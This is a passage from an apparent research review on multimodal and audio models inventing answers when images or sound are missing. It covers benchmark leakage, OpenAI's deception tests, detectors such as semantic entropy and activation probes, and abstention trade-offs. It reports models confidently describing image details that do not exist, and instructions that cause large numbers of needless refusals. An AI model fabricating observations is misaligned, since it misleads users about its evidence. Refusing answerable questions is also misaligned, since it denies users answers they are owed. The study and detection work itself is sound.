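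As with audio, chance inflates the share of accuracy that models keep when the input is missing. The problem is worst for VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where a model that scored 75% with the images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. For three of the other benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, so chance can be subtracted. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MicroVQA covers microscopy. The last three columns are calculated from these counts, and all figures are percentages.

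| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| | MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| | MicroVQA | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
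| | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| | MicroVQA | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The prior still helps a lot when the images are missing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half or more of their advantage over chance, similar to the averages for audio. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Either it relied more on the images or it more often declined to pick an option when there were none.

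*Mirage* states that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. These counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. Images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points from 32.1% on MicroVQA, and by 39.9 points from 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim is too strong as written.

The MMMU-Pro result is the most surprising, because the benchmark's makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. Later, stronger models evidently find clues in the text that the filter missed, or have seen some of the questions during training. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, which suggests the model had learned something about how these datasets are put together.

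### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

A model can score well using only such patterns. The researchers took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, also without images, it beat all the leading multimodal systems in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

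This result means that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many of the answers, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can read an X-ray. The model does not necessarily know more about X-rays than a radiologist does, since it had trained on 100,000 questions with the same structure and the radiologists presumably had not. Its written explanations were also comparable to the reference explanations, and sometimes indistinguishable from them, so a reply that cites convincing visual details does not prove that the model used an image.

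### Telling the model that the image is gone

The researchers tested GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA with the images removed. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when they added to the ordinary prompt a statement that the image had been removed and a request for its best guess and its reasons. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better with the ordinary prompt in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tries.

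Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, and that it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it proceeds as if there were an image. The drop in accuracy is real, but it may occur because a model told that the image is gone declines more often, despite the request to guess, and a reply without a selected option counts as wrong. The researchers could check this by counting such replies. They also ran the comparison on only one model.

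Whatever the cause, researchers who tell a model to "guess without the image" to find questions that don't need an image will miss some of them. For users, that prompt is still better despite its lower accuracy, because the reply is openly a guess. The ordinary prompt produces a few more correct answers, but the model supports all of them with details of an image that doesn't exist.

### What B-Clean removes

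Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks. They run every candidate model without images, delete each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, this deleted about three quarters of each benchmark.

Luck accounts for much of this, by the same arithmetic as for the audio fragments. With three programs that pick independently and at random among k options, B-Clean would delete a share of

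1 − (1 − 1/k)³

of the questions even if the text contained no clues. This comes to 57.8% with four options and 48.8% with five. The table compares these figures with the actual share, in percent. The fourth column uses each model's measured accuracy without images and assumes that the three models' successes are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Options | Deleted by random guessers | Deleted if successes were unrelated | Actually deleted |
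|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 57.8 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 74.3 |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 48.8 | 79.0 | 77.0 |

B-Clean deleted clearly more questions than luck alone would, so the text does help. On MicroVQA, though, the models' advantage seems to be spread thinly over many questions, because the share deleted is only 2 points below the figure in the fourth column. If a fixed group of questions gave away their answers, the three models would tend to succeed on the same ones, and the share would be well below that figure. So a second run on MicroVQA would probably delete a rather different set. Using more candidate models also deletes more questions, and ten models guessing at random would delete 94% of a four-option benchmark.

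Many of the deleted questions are still good tests of vision. Based on the published counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 42% of the deleted MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 82% with them. The remaining questions are those that every candidate model answered wrongly without images, so a candidate that repeated those answers when shown the images would score 0. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice.

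*Mirage* emphasizes that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. Both changes were between second and third place, and the final gaps of 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514 could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. The paper also recommends reporting how much accuracy differs with and without images. This seems more useful than deleting questions, since it keeps the whole benchmark and doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

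### OpenAI's tests with missing images

Developers can train models against mirages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing important content, such as an image, from users' requests during training and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. It classified 87% of the replies from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

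The improvement is large, but the test closely resembles the training, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of missing input. *Mirage* found high mirage rates in every model it tested, including GPT-5.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on the same benchmark for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but now measured how often each model attempted an answer. It also separated prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from those with lenient ones. With strict requirements, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. With lenient requirements, the rates were 34.1% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for GPT-5.2.

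The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to about 34% for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that the model got worse, because the measure changed. The new measure counts attempts that the model openly marks as guesses, which the old one might not have counted as deceptive. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be compared, though, and GPT-5.2 did much worse. OpenAI attributes this partly to the strict prompts, which forced a choice between obeying the format and abstaining. This fits GPT-5.2, whose rate was 34.8 points higher with strict requirements. But the same requirements made no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 did about 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even with lenient requirements.

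Between the same two models, the deception rate that OpenAI measured in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore have a lower deception rate in general use and still invent more answers when an image is missing, which is one reason to test missing images separately.

The GPT-5.2 figures appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published for this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead estimates deception from representative ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) have no comparable section on deception, and the GPT-5.6 estimates are based on simulated conversations that exclude any containing images. The GPT-5.4 card also reports that, on health questions, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. OpenAI has since released a much more capable model,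 described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so none of these rates should be taken as current.

### Erasing part of an object

A picture with one part removed is a closer parallel to a masked word. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 118 photographs and erased an essential part of an object in each, mostly with an AI image editor. Their standard example is an airplane without engines. People checked every edited image and discarded the unnatural ones. The researchers then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

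The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93 to 98% of the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" for only 44.1 to 75.4% of the edited ones. The table shows the percentages for five of the ten models.

| Model | Original: visible | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |
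| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten models, but also the lowest rate of "clearly visible" for a part that wasn't there. Most of its errors were "hard to see", which is still wrong but would at least prompt a careful user to look again. Qwen 3.5 Flash was almost as inaccurate and nearly always confident. A single accuracy figure hides this difference, as R did for masked speech. (With 118 images, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so small differences between models mean little.)

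"Not visible" was a valid answer option, so reluctance to abstain can't explain the errors. Either the models failed to detect that the part was missing, or their prior expectations outweighed the visual evidence.

Several results point to expectation as the cause. Guo and colleagues tested two of the models on another benchmark, in which the absent things have weaker ties to the scene (such as cups at a juice stall), and both did substantially better. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. When three models could crop the image and adjust its contrast, their scores changed by 5 points or less, and more reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. Some models explained the missing part by assuming that it was hidden behind something or outside the frame.

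The researchers also inserted a made-up report that an object detector had failed to find the part. On average, correct answers rose from 56% to 66% when the report came before the model's answer, and to 64% when it came afterwards. Guo and colleagues interpret the remaining errors as a sign that the models are convinced the part is there. But real detectors often miss things, so ignoring the report can be reasonable. The researchers also didn't test the same report with the original photographs. If it had made models deny plainly visible parts, the modest gain would only have shown that they defer to the report.

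Two object detectors failed in a different way from the vision-language models. At its usual threshold, one, YOLOE, almost never reported an erased part, but it also missed many parts in the original photographs. Strong expectations probably help the vision-language models recognise parts that are there, but also lead them to report parts that have been erased.

### Covering an object instead of erasing it

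An image editor can remove an object and fill the hole with plausible background, much as a sound engineer can cut out a word and join the ends. Covering the word "Boston" with noise is more like putting a black patch over the object. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tests this directly by blackening the exact pixels of the object in question, blackening the whole box around it, or replacing the object with something irrelevant, while keeping the questions the same.

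On all three benchmarks in the study, the models answered "yes" less often after the black masks covered the object, but the rate stayed well above zero. Their preference for "yes" over "no" also shrank, but not to the level measured with no image. The researchers conclude that the rest of the scene can keep a model answering "yes" when the object is no longer visible. The mention of Miami in the Boston recording may have worked in the same way.

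A model that answers "yes" when asked about a blackened object isn't always wrong. If only the object's pixels are black, its outline remains, and a person might well recognise a giraffe from the silhouette. Blacking out the whole box around the object hides the outline, but then the right answer to "Is there a giraffe?" may be "I can't tell" instead of "no". The images with replaced objects are the least ambiguous, because the object is gone and something else is clearly visible in its place.

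### Questions that a picture cannot settle

Vision researchers studied invented content and unanswerable questions well before the current models. Guo and colleagues point out that invented objects first turned up in image-captioning systems that predate large language models. Another early source was VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind and visually impaired people asked about their own photographs because they needed the answers and couldn't check the pictures themselves. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in a picture, notes that many of these photographs lack the evidence for a confident answer.

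*VB* also improves on most speech tests in two ways. Models must pick the reason a claim can't be settled from a list of visibility factors. Each image is also changed as little as possible, so that a model should revise its judgement only when the relevant evidence changes. The control masks in the Boston and steak recordings serve the same purpose.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests eight models on the positions of objects in clear, partly hidden and fully hidden views, with "Cannot determine" as an option. It reports accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. Repeating the test with 600 open-ended questions gave closely matching results. This is relevant to audio too, where the longer lists of results come mostly from multiple-choice tests and it is unclear how much the options encourage guessing.

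A refusal doesn't always show that a model has detected the problem. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models with unanswerable questions about surreal images. PaliGemma, an older open model, most often replied that it was not trained to answer the question, a stock phrase unrelated to the image. Qwen2-Audio's high R on masked recordings may have a similar explanation. On the surreal images, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini justified their answers by resemblance, for instance that a thing with a fish tail is probably related to water.

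### Video without frames or sound

Two of the six benchmarks in *Mirage*, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, consist of questions about videos. Models normally receive up to 50 still frames from each video. When the researchers withheld all the frames, accuracy again remained high. Across the study's benchmarks, models kept 60 to 99% of their accuracy, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end, so the video questions are probably not the easiest to guess.

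These results don't show what happens when a soundtrack is missing, because the models received frames without sound even in the normal condition. To test for invented sounds, researchers would have to mute a video or replace its soundtrack with another video's, then ask what can be heard. If the video shows a dog barking, "barking" is the obvious answer with or without sound.

Srinivasan and colleagues added photographs to spoken captions, and their results suggest that a picture can strongly influence a recogniser's guesses about missing speech. But they had trained their recogniser to fill gaps, so the results don't show how often a present-day model would describe the sound of a silent video.

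### Where the parallel with speech breaks down

With images as with speech, models make specific, confident guesses, and wording that takes the input for granted seems to encourage them.

Larger gaps seem to be easier for models to notice in speech, but these results don't suggest the same for images. Speech models were more likely to report a problem when the mask was wider, and the Qwen models often declined to answer when the whole recording was silent. With images, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer to at least half of the chart questions when the whole chart was missing, and it claimed to see an erased part in 42% of the edited photographs. The questions and settings in these two image tests are too different for a direct comparison.

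When the engine has been erased from a picture, a model can correctly answer "no" to "Is the engine visible?" from the picture alone, but a recording with the city masked doesn't support any answer to "Which city does the second speaker like?" *MissingBench-Verified* therefore measures false reports about the input, and a model could do well on it and still invent an answer when it should abstain.

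Expectations also differ in strength. Almost every airplane has engines, so a model that reports them is making a good guess about airplanes in general. Strong expectations can't explain why models answered "London", or why Gemini 3 Pro invented a license plate, where one combination of letters and digits is about as likely as any other. The closest visual counterpart to the Boston recording would be showing a model a photograph of a shop with the name on its sign blurred out, then asking for the shop's name.

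## Can a guess be detected before or after it is spoken?

A fabricated answer can read exactly like a supported one, but software running alongside the model can check more than the wording. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, have it answer the same question several more times, or inspect the numbers it computes internally. Some of these checks need a finished answer, while others can run beforehand. This timing matters most for voice assistants, which can't take back an answer they have already spoken.

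### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it will get the answer right. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, mixed noise into speech at many levels and had Qwen2-Audio transcribe each recording. Separately, they asked it to predict, yes or no, whether its transcription would be free of errors. It mostly answered yes, even for recordings in which it got many words wrong. Giving it an example of a recording it could transcribe and one it couldn't made only a modest difference.

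Text models also overstate their confidence when asked for a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Yet *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Both findings can be true: if a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, it is badly overconfident, but rejecting every answer below 97% would catch every error.

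Researchers usually measure this kind of separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each answer a score for how doubtful it is. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to correctness and 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

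Stated confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937 for the two text models that Meyer and colleagues tested on 100 trivia questions. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the request for a confidence score also moved 4 to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Answering the same question ten times

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues and describes three steps. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

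H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. To decide whether two answers belong together, a separate language model checks whether each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "She likes Paris the most" count as one answer.

Suppose a model is asked ten times about the recording with "Boston" masked, and it answers Paris four times, London three times, Rome twice and Miami once. If we treat these proportions as probabilities, the entropy is H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. If the model answers "Boston" all ten times when the word is audible, H is 0. Any threshold between 0 and 1.28 would flag the guesses but not the real answer.

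The samples have to be drawn at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The one-word masking experiment used near-greedy settings, which make a model repeat its most likely guess even when that guess has a low probability, so the entropy would have been close to 0.

The method is slow. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers require 45 comparisons, and the user has to wait for all ten before hearing anything.

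### How well this works for audio

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared several such methods on three audio models. They used the answer each model gave at a temperature of 0.1 as its reply and sampled ten more at a temperature of 1 to measure uncertainty. One alternative to semantic entropy was P(True), which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" when asked whether the audio supports its own answer. Another was normalized entropy, which averages how improbable each generated token was under the model and ignores meaning.

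The table shows how well three of the methods separate wrong replies from right ones, measured by AUROC. MMAU is a general benchmark, AQUA-Bench contains the unanswerable multiple-choice questions described earlier, and the last set tests for invented sounds.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 71 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
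| | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 74 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| AQUA-Bench | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 76 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Audio-Hallucination | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

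Semantic entropy works well on MMAU and moderately well on the other two sets, where P(True) is erratic. P(True) is the best method for Audio Flamingo 3 on AQUA-Bench but slightly worse than chance for the same model on invented sounds. A developer would therefore have to test a detector on the particular model and the particular kind of failure, since success on a general benchmark is weak evidence that it will work for either.

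Good detection doesn't make a poor model useful. Kuan and colleagues also withheld answers in steps, starting with the most doubtful, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. For Audio Flamingo 3 on AQUA-Bench, the average was 40% with P(True), up from 18% without it. Even a perfect detector would have raised it to only about 49%, because so few of the model's answers were right.

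Researchers also tried using uncertainty to decide when a model should reason for longer. This helped only where longer reasoning was useful anyway. Most of the questions had a short list of possible answers, so it is unclear how well these methods work when a model can answer freely.

### Guesses that never vary

Sampling detects a guess only when the model's answers vary. If the model gives its most likely answer with probability p, the chance that ten independent samples all produce it is p^10. When p is 20%, that chance is about one in ten million, so the samples will almost certainly differ. The chance rises to about 60% when p is 95%, and to about 90% when p is 99%.

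Semantic entropy should therefore detect a guess on the masked Boston recording if the model spreads its probability over many cities, as it ought to. It should fail when the question has one obvious but unsupported answer, such as Gutenberg for the printer of Luther's writings. It would also fail on the Boston recording if the mention of Miami pushed nearly all the probability onto that city.

Text models often repeat their mistakes. In the trivia test, one model gave the same wrong answer in all three additional samples for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such repeated errors stayed equally common or became more common as models grew larger, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. All four types of detector it evaluated performed poorly on the repeated errors. If speech models follow the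 same pattern, sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors as they improve.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small predictor that takes some of a model's internal activations as input. The activations are the vectors that each layer computes for each token. In the simplest version, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, the probe multiplies each number in one such vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

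p = σ(w · u), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here u is the vector of activations and w is the vector of weights. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and u = (2, −1, 0.5), the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, and the probe predicts a 71% chance of an invented answer. If u = (−1, 1, 1), the total is −0.7 and the predicted chance is 33%. Researchers fit the weights using questions for which they already know whether the model invented an answer, and they leave the model itself unchanged.

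A probe can pick up information that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence along two nearly perpendicular directions in their activations, so a change along one has little effect on the other.

A probe can also run before the answer exists. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) tested this on five text models. On SQuAD questions, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86 across the models from the prompt alone, and 0.80 to 0.88 once the answer was available. Asking the models beforehand how confident they were gave only 0.51 to 0.58. The prompt-only probes did worse on questions that require combining several facts (0.59 to 0.75), presumably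 because the model has more chances to make a mistake while writing the answer.

Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe. That includes the developer and anyone running an open model, but not a company that uses a closed model through an API.

### Probe against sampling on unanswerable speech

Nesterenko and colleagues adapted this method to Qwen2-Audio and the 235 unanswerable questions about human speech. They sampled ten replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and fitted probes to predict the share that gave an answer instead of abstaining. They tried four layers, with four ways of choosing or averaging the vectors at each layer. The table shows the AUROC for predicting which questions the model would answer anyway.

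| Vectors the probe used | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position in the prompt | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| Average over the text | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.747 |
| Average over everything | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Average over the audio | 0.319 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The best probe scored 0.773, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.671 to 0.863. Semantic entropy over the same ten replies scored 0.506 (0.405 to 0.600), which is no better than chance.

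The researchers' explanation is that the model fabricates the same answer every time. Their evidence is that its ten replies received the same verdict on 92% of the questions, but the verdict records only whether a reply gives an answer. Ten replies naming ten different printers would all count as fabricated and share a verdict. The 92% shows that the model nearly always answered a given question or nearly always declined it, but not that its invented answers were identical. Reporting how many different meanings the ten replies had would settle this.

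The task also puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Ten abstentions all mean the same thing, so their entropy is 0, as it is for ten replies naming Gutenberg. Semantic entropy may detect scattered guesses well, but it can't distinguish consistent answering from consistent abstaining. The probe was fitted to make that distinction, so the result is only weak evidence that sampling fails to detect fabricated answers about speech.

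It is also unclear how useful the probe would be. When the model abstains, the user will see that without a detector. A developer needs a way to tell fabricated answers from supported ones, and the evaluation contained no answerable questions. A probe that measured only how ready the model is to answer would score well on these 235 questions, but it would also block clear questions that the model answers correctly.

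Nesterenko and colleagues left out the answerable questions partly because grading ten replies to each would have taken 1,410 more judgements. They also argue that a probe could do well on a mixed set just by detecting which questions are unanswerable. That would be a problem if the probe relied on quirks in the crowdworkers' phrasing, but otherwise detecting unanswerable questions is what an abstention system has to do. Running the existing probe on the 141 answerable questions would be a good first test.

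The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The model left only 25 of the 235 questions unanswered, so the confidence interval is wide. The 0.773 is the best of sixteen results, so it is probably a little too high, although three neighboring results between 0.73 and 0.77 suggest it isn't a fluke. They also didn't choose a threshold, so they don't report how many fabricated answers the probe would stop or how many good ones it would block.

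Several questions share each recording, so the study avoided the common mistake of putting questions about the same passage in both the training and the test data. When the researchers dropped this precaution, an AUROC that should have been about chance rose to nearly 1.

They conclude from the poor results for the audio vectors that the risk shows up in how the model combines the question with the recording, not in its encoding of the recording alone. This may be true, but if the recording comes before the question in the prompt, the model computes the audio vectors before it processes the question. The vectors would then be identical for every question about that recording, so no probe could use them to tell those questions apart.

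### Probes for invented images

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a vision-language model isn't using an image it was given. The answer alone doesn't show this, so they ran each question with and without the image and compared the replies. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image a mirage. If the model was run without the image and said it couldn't answer, they labelled the reply with the image a non-mirage. They discarded the remaining cases.

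This is a reasonable proxy, but it mislabels some good answers. If a model examines an X-ray and finds what it would have guessed without the image, the proxy still counts its answer as a mirage.

Surface wording could reveal the label, so the researchers also had a language model paraphrase each question four times. When one version led to a mirage and another didn't, they kept the two as a matched pair for training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three kinds of predictor trained on these pairs, where chance is 50%.

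| Model | Benchmark | Words of the reply only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| | MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| | MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The linear probe uses the activations from a single run. It was clearly better than the word-based predictor on VQA-RAD, but only 1 to 3 points better on MMMU-Pro with Qwen and on MedXpertQA with Ovis. A small neural network did about as well as the linear probe (57 to 72%), and a linear probe on all layers at once did worse (51 to 67%).

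The difference probe is far more accurate, but it subtracts the model's activations without the image from those with it. Once trained, it doesn't need a matched pair of questions, but every answer it checks requires a second run without the image. Its high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a developer with both runs could compare the two replies, which is how the researchers assigned the labels. All of these probes also use activations from the finished reply, so they can't stop an answer before the model writes it.

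Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two forms of mirage: the model either answers from the text alone or forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. They suggest that the second form occurs on VQA-RAD, where the probes work best and the question text helps little. Compared with a generic prompt, the question lowered Ovis's log-probability for the right answer by an average of 0.41 on VQA-RAD but raised it by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro.

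The split is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. VQA-RAD also uses yes-or-no and free-form questions instead of multiple choice, which could make its mirages easier to detect. Training only on questions that seemed to require an image didn't improve the probes on the other two benchmarks. The researchers present the split as a hypothesis and note that they have no causal evidence. To get it, they would have to alter the activations a probe relies on and see whether the mirages change.

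### Detecting speech that the model can't make out

Javadi and colleagues also built a predictor for speech that uses the vectors from Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder, before the language model has processed them. It sorts recordings into four classes by the predicted share of words the model will get wrong: none, up to 10%, up to 30%, or more. It picked the right class for 82.6% of the test recordings and 79.6% of those with unfamiliar voices and noises. Using thresholds on the average probability of the words in the model's transcript was less accurate, at 69.2% and 68.3%. The predictor adds almost no delay, and an assistant could use it to decide when to ask the speaker to repeat something before answering.

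This success is consistent with the poor results for audio vectors on unanswerable questions. The encoder's vectors can reveal whether speech is intelligible because that depends on the sound, but whether an intact recording answers a particular question also depends on the question.

The researchers tested noise that covers whole recordings, so it is uncertain whether the error-rate predictor would notice half a second of noise masking one word. Even a perfect predictor would not be enough, because the error rate counts all words equally. The Boston recording has sixteen words, so losing either "Boston" or "you" gives an error rate of about 6%. Both copies would fall into the class of up to 10%, although only the one missing "you" still answers the question. An assistant that asked for a repetition in both cases would commit an over-refusal when "you" was missing, and an assistant that ignored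 such small losses would still name a city when "Boston" was missing.

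## What makes models guess less, and what does it cost?

The cheapest remedy is an instruction that allows the model to decline, but it can also make the model refuse questions it should answer. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the questions people ask are unanswerable. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions and the recording fails to settle 50 of them. (The 50 is an assumption. The true share will vary a lot between a quiet office and a busy street.)

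On synthesized speech, Nesterenko and colleagues found that the abstention instruction cut Qwen2-Audio's fabrication rate from 92.5% to 17.5% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.7% to 61.7%. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, fabrications would fall from about 46 to 9, while refusals of answerable questions would rise from about 64 to 586. The instruction would therefore add about 520 needless refusals and prevent about 37 fabrications, or about 14 needless refusals for each fabrication prevented.

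The trade looked much better in the test itself, where 40 of the 100 questions were unanswerable. The instruction prevented 30 inventions there and added 33 refusals. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, the number of needless refusals per invention prevented is

(1 − u)/u × (rise in over-refusal rate)/(fall in fabrication rate).

The first fraction depends only on the share of questions that are unanswerable. It is 1.5 when 40% are unanswerable, 19 when 5% are, and 99 when 1% are. The second fraction depends on the model and the remedy, and here it is 0.55/0.75, or 0.73.

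The table shows the same calculation for all four combinations of system and speech that Nesterenko and colleagues tested, again with 1,000 questions, 50 of them unanswerable.

| Speech | System | Inventions prevented | Needless refusals added | Refusals per invention prevented | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | Qwen2-Audio | 37 | 520 | 14 | 140 |
| Synthesized | Cascade | 30 | 63 | 2 | 79 |
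| Human | Qwen2-Audio | 12 | 7 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Human | Cascade | 10 | 101 | 10 | 34 |

If an invented answer does five times as much harm as a needless refusal, the instruction is worth using for the cascade on synthesized speech and for Qwen2-Audio on human speech, but not in the other two cases. Even where it causes few needless refusals, it may not prevent many invented answers. With the instruction, Qwen2-Audio would still invent answers to about 35 of the 50 unanswerable questions about human speech.

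The 520 refusals look less alarming given the last column. With the instruction, the share of answerable questions about synthesized speech that Qwen2-Audio answered correctly fell from 30% to 15%, a net loss of about 140 correct answers. The other 380 or so refusals replaced replies that were wrong or hedged. These are still over-refusals, because the recording contained the answer, but the user loses little when a refusal replaces a wrong answer.

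### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compared instructing a model with training it, which can change what the model does by default. They used Qwen2-Audio and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMAU. To build the training data, they had the model answer each question five times. They kept the correct answer as the target only if the model was right every time. Otherwise, they replaced it with "I don't know", which happened for 63.5% of the questions. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on these targets.

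They also tried three methods that need no training: an instruction that allowed "I don't know", a request to reason step by step, and a procedure in which the model identified the type of audio, transcribed or described it, and then answered. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Refusals that replaced a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
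| No change | 556 | 444 | 0 | – |
| Instruction | 521 | 329 | 150 | 94 (63%) |
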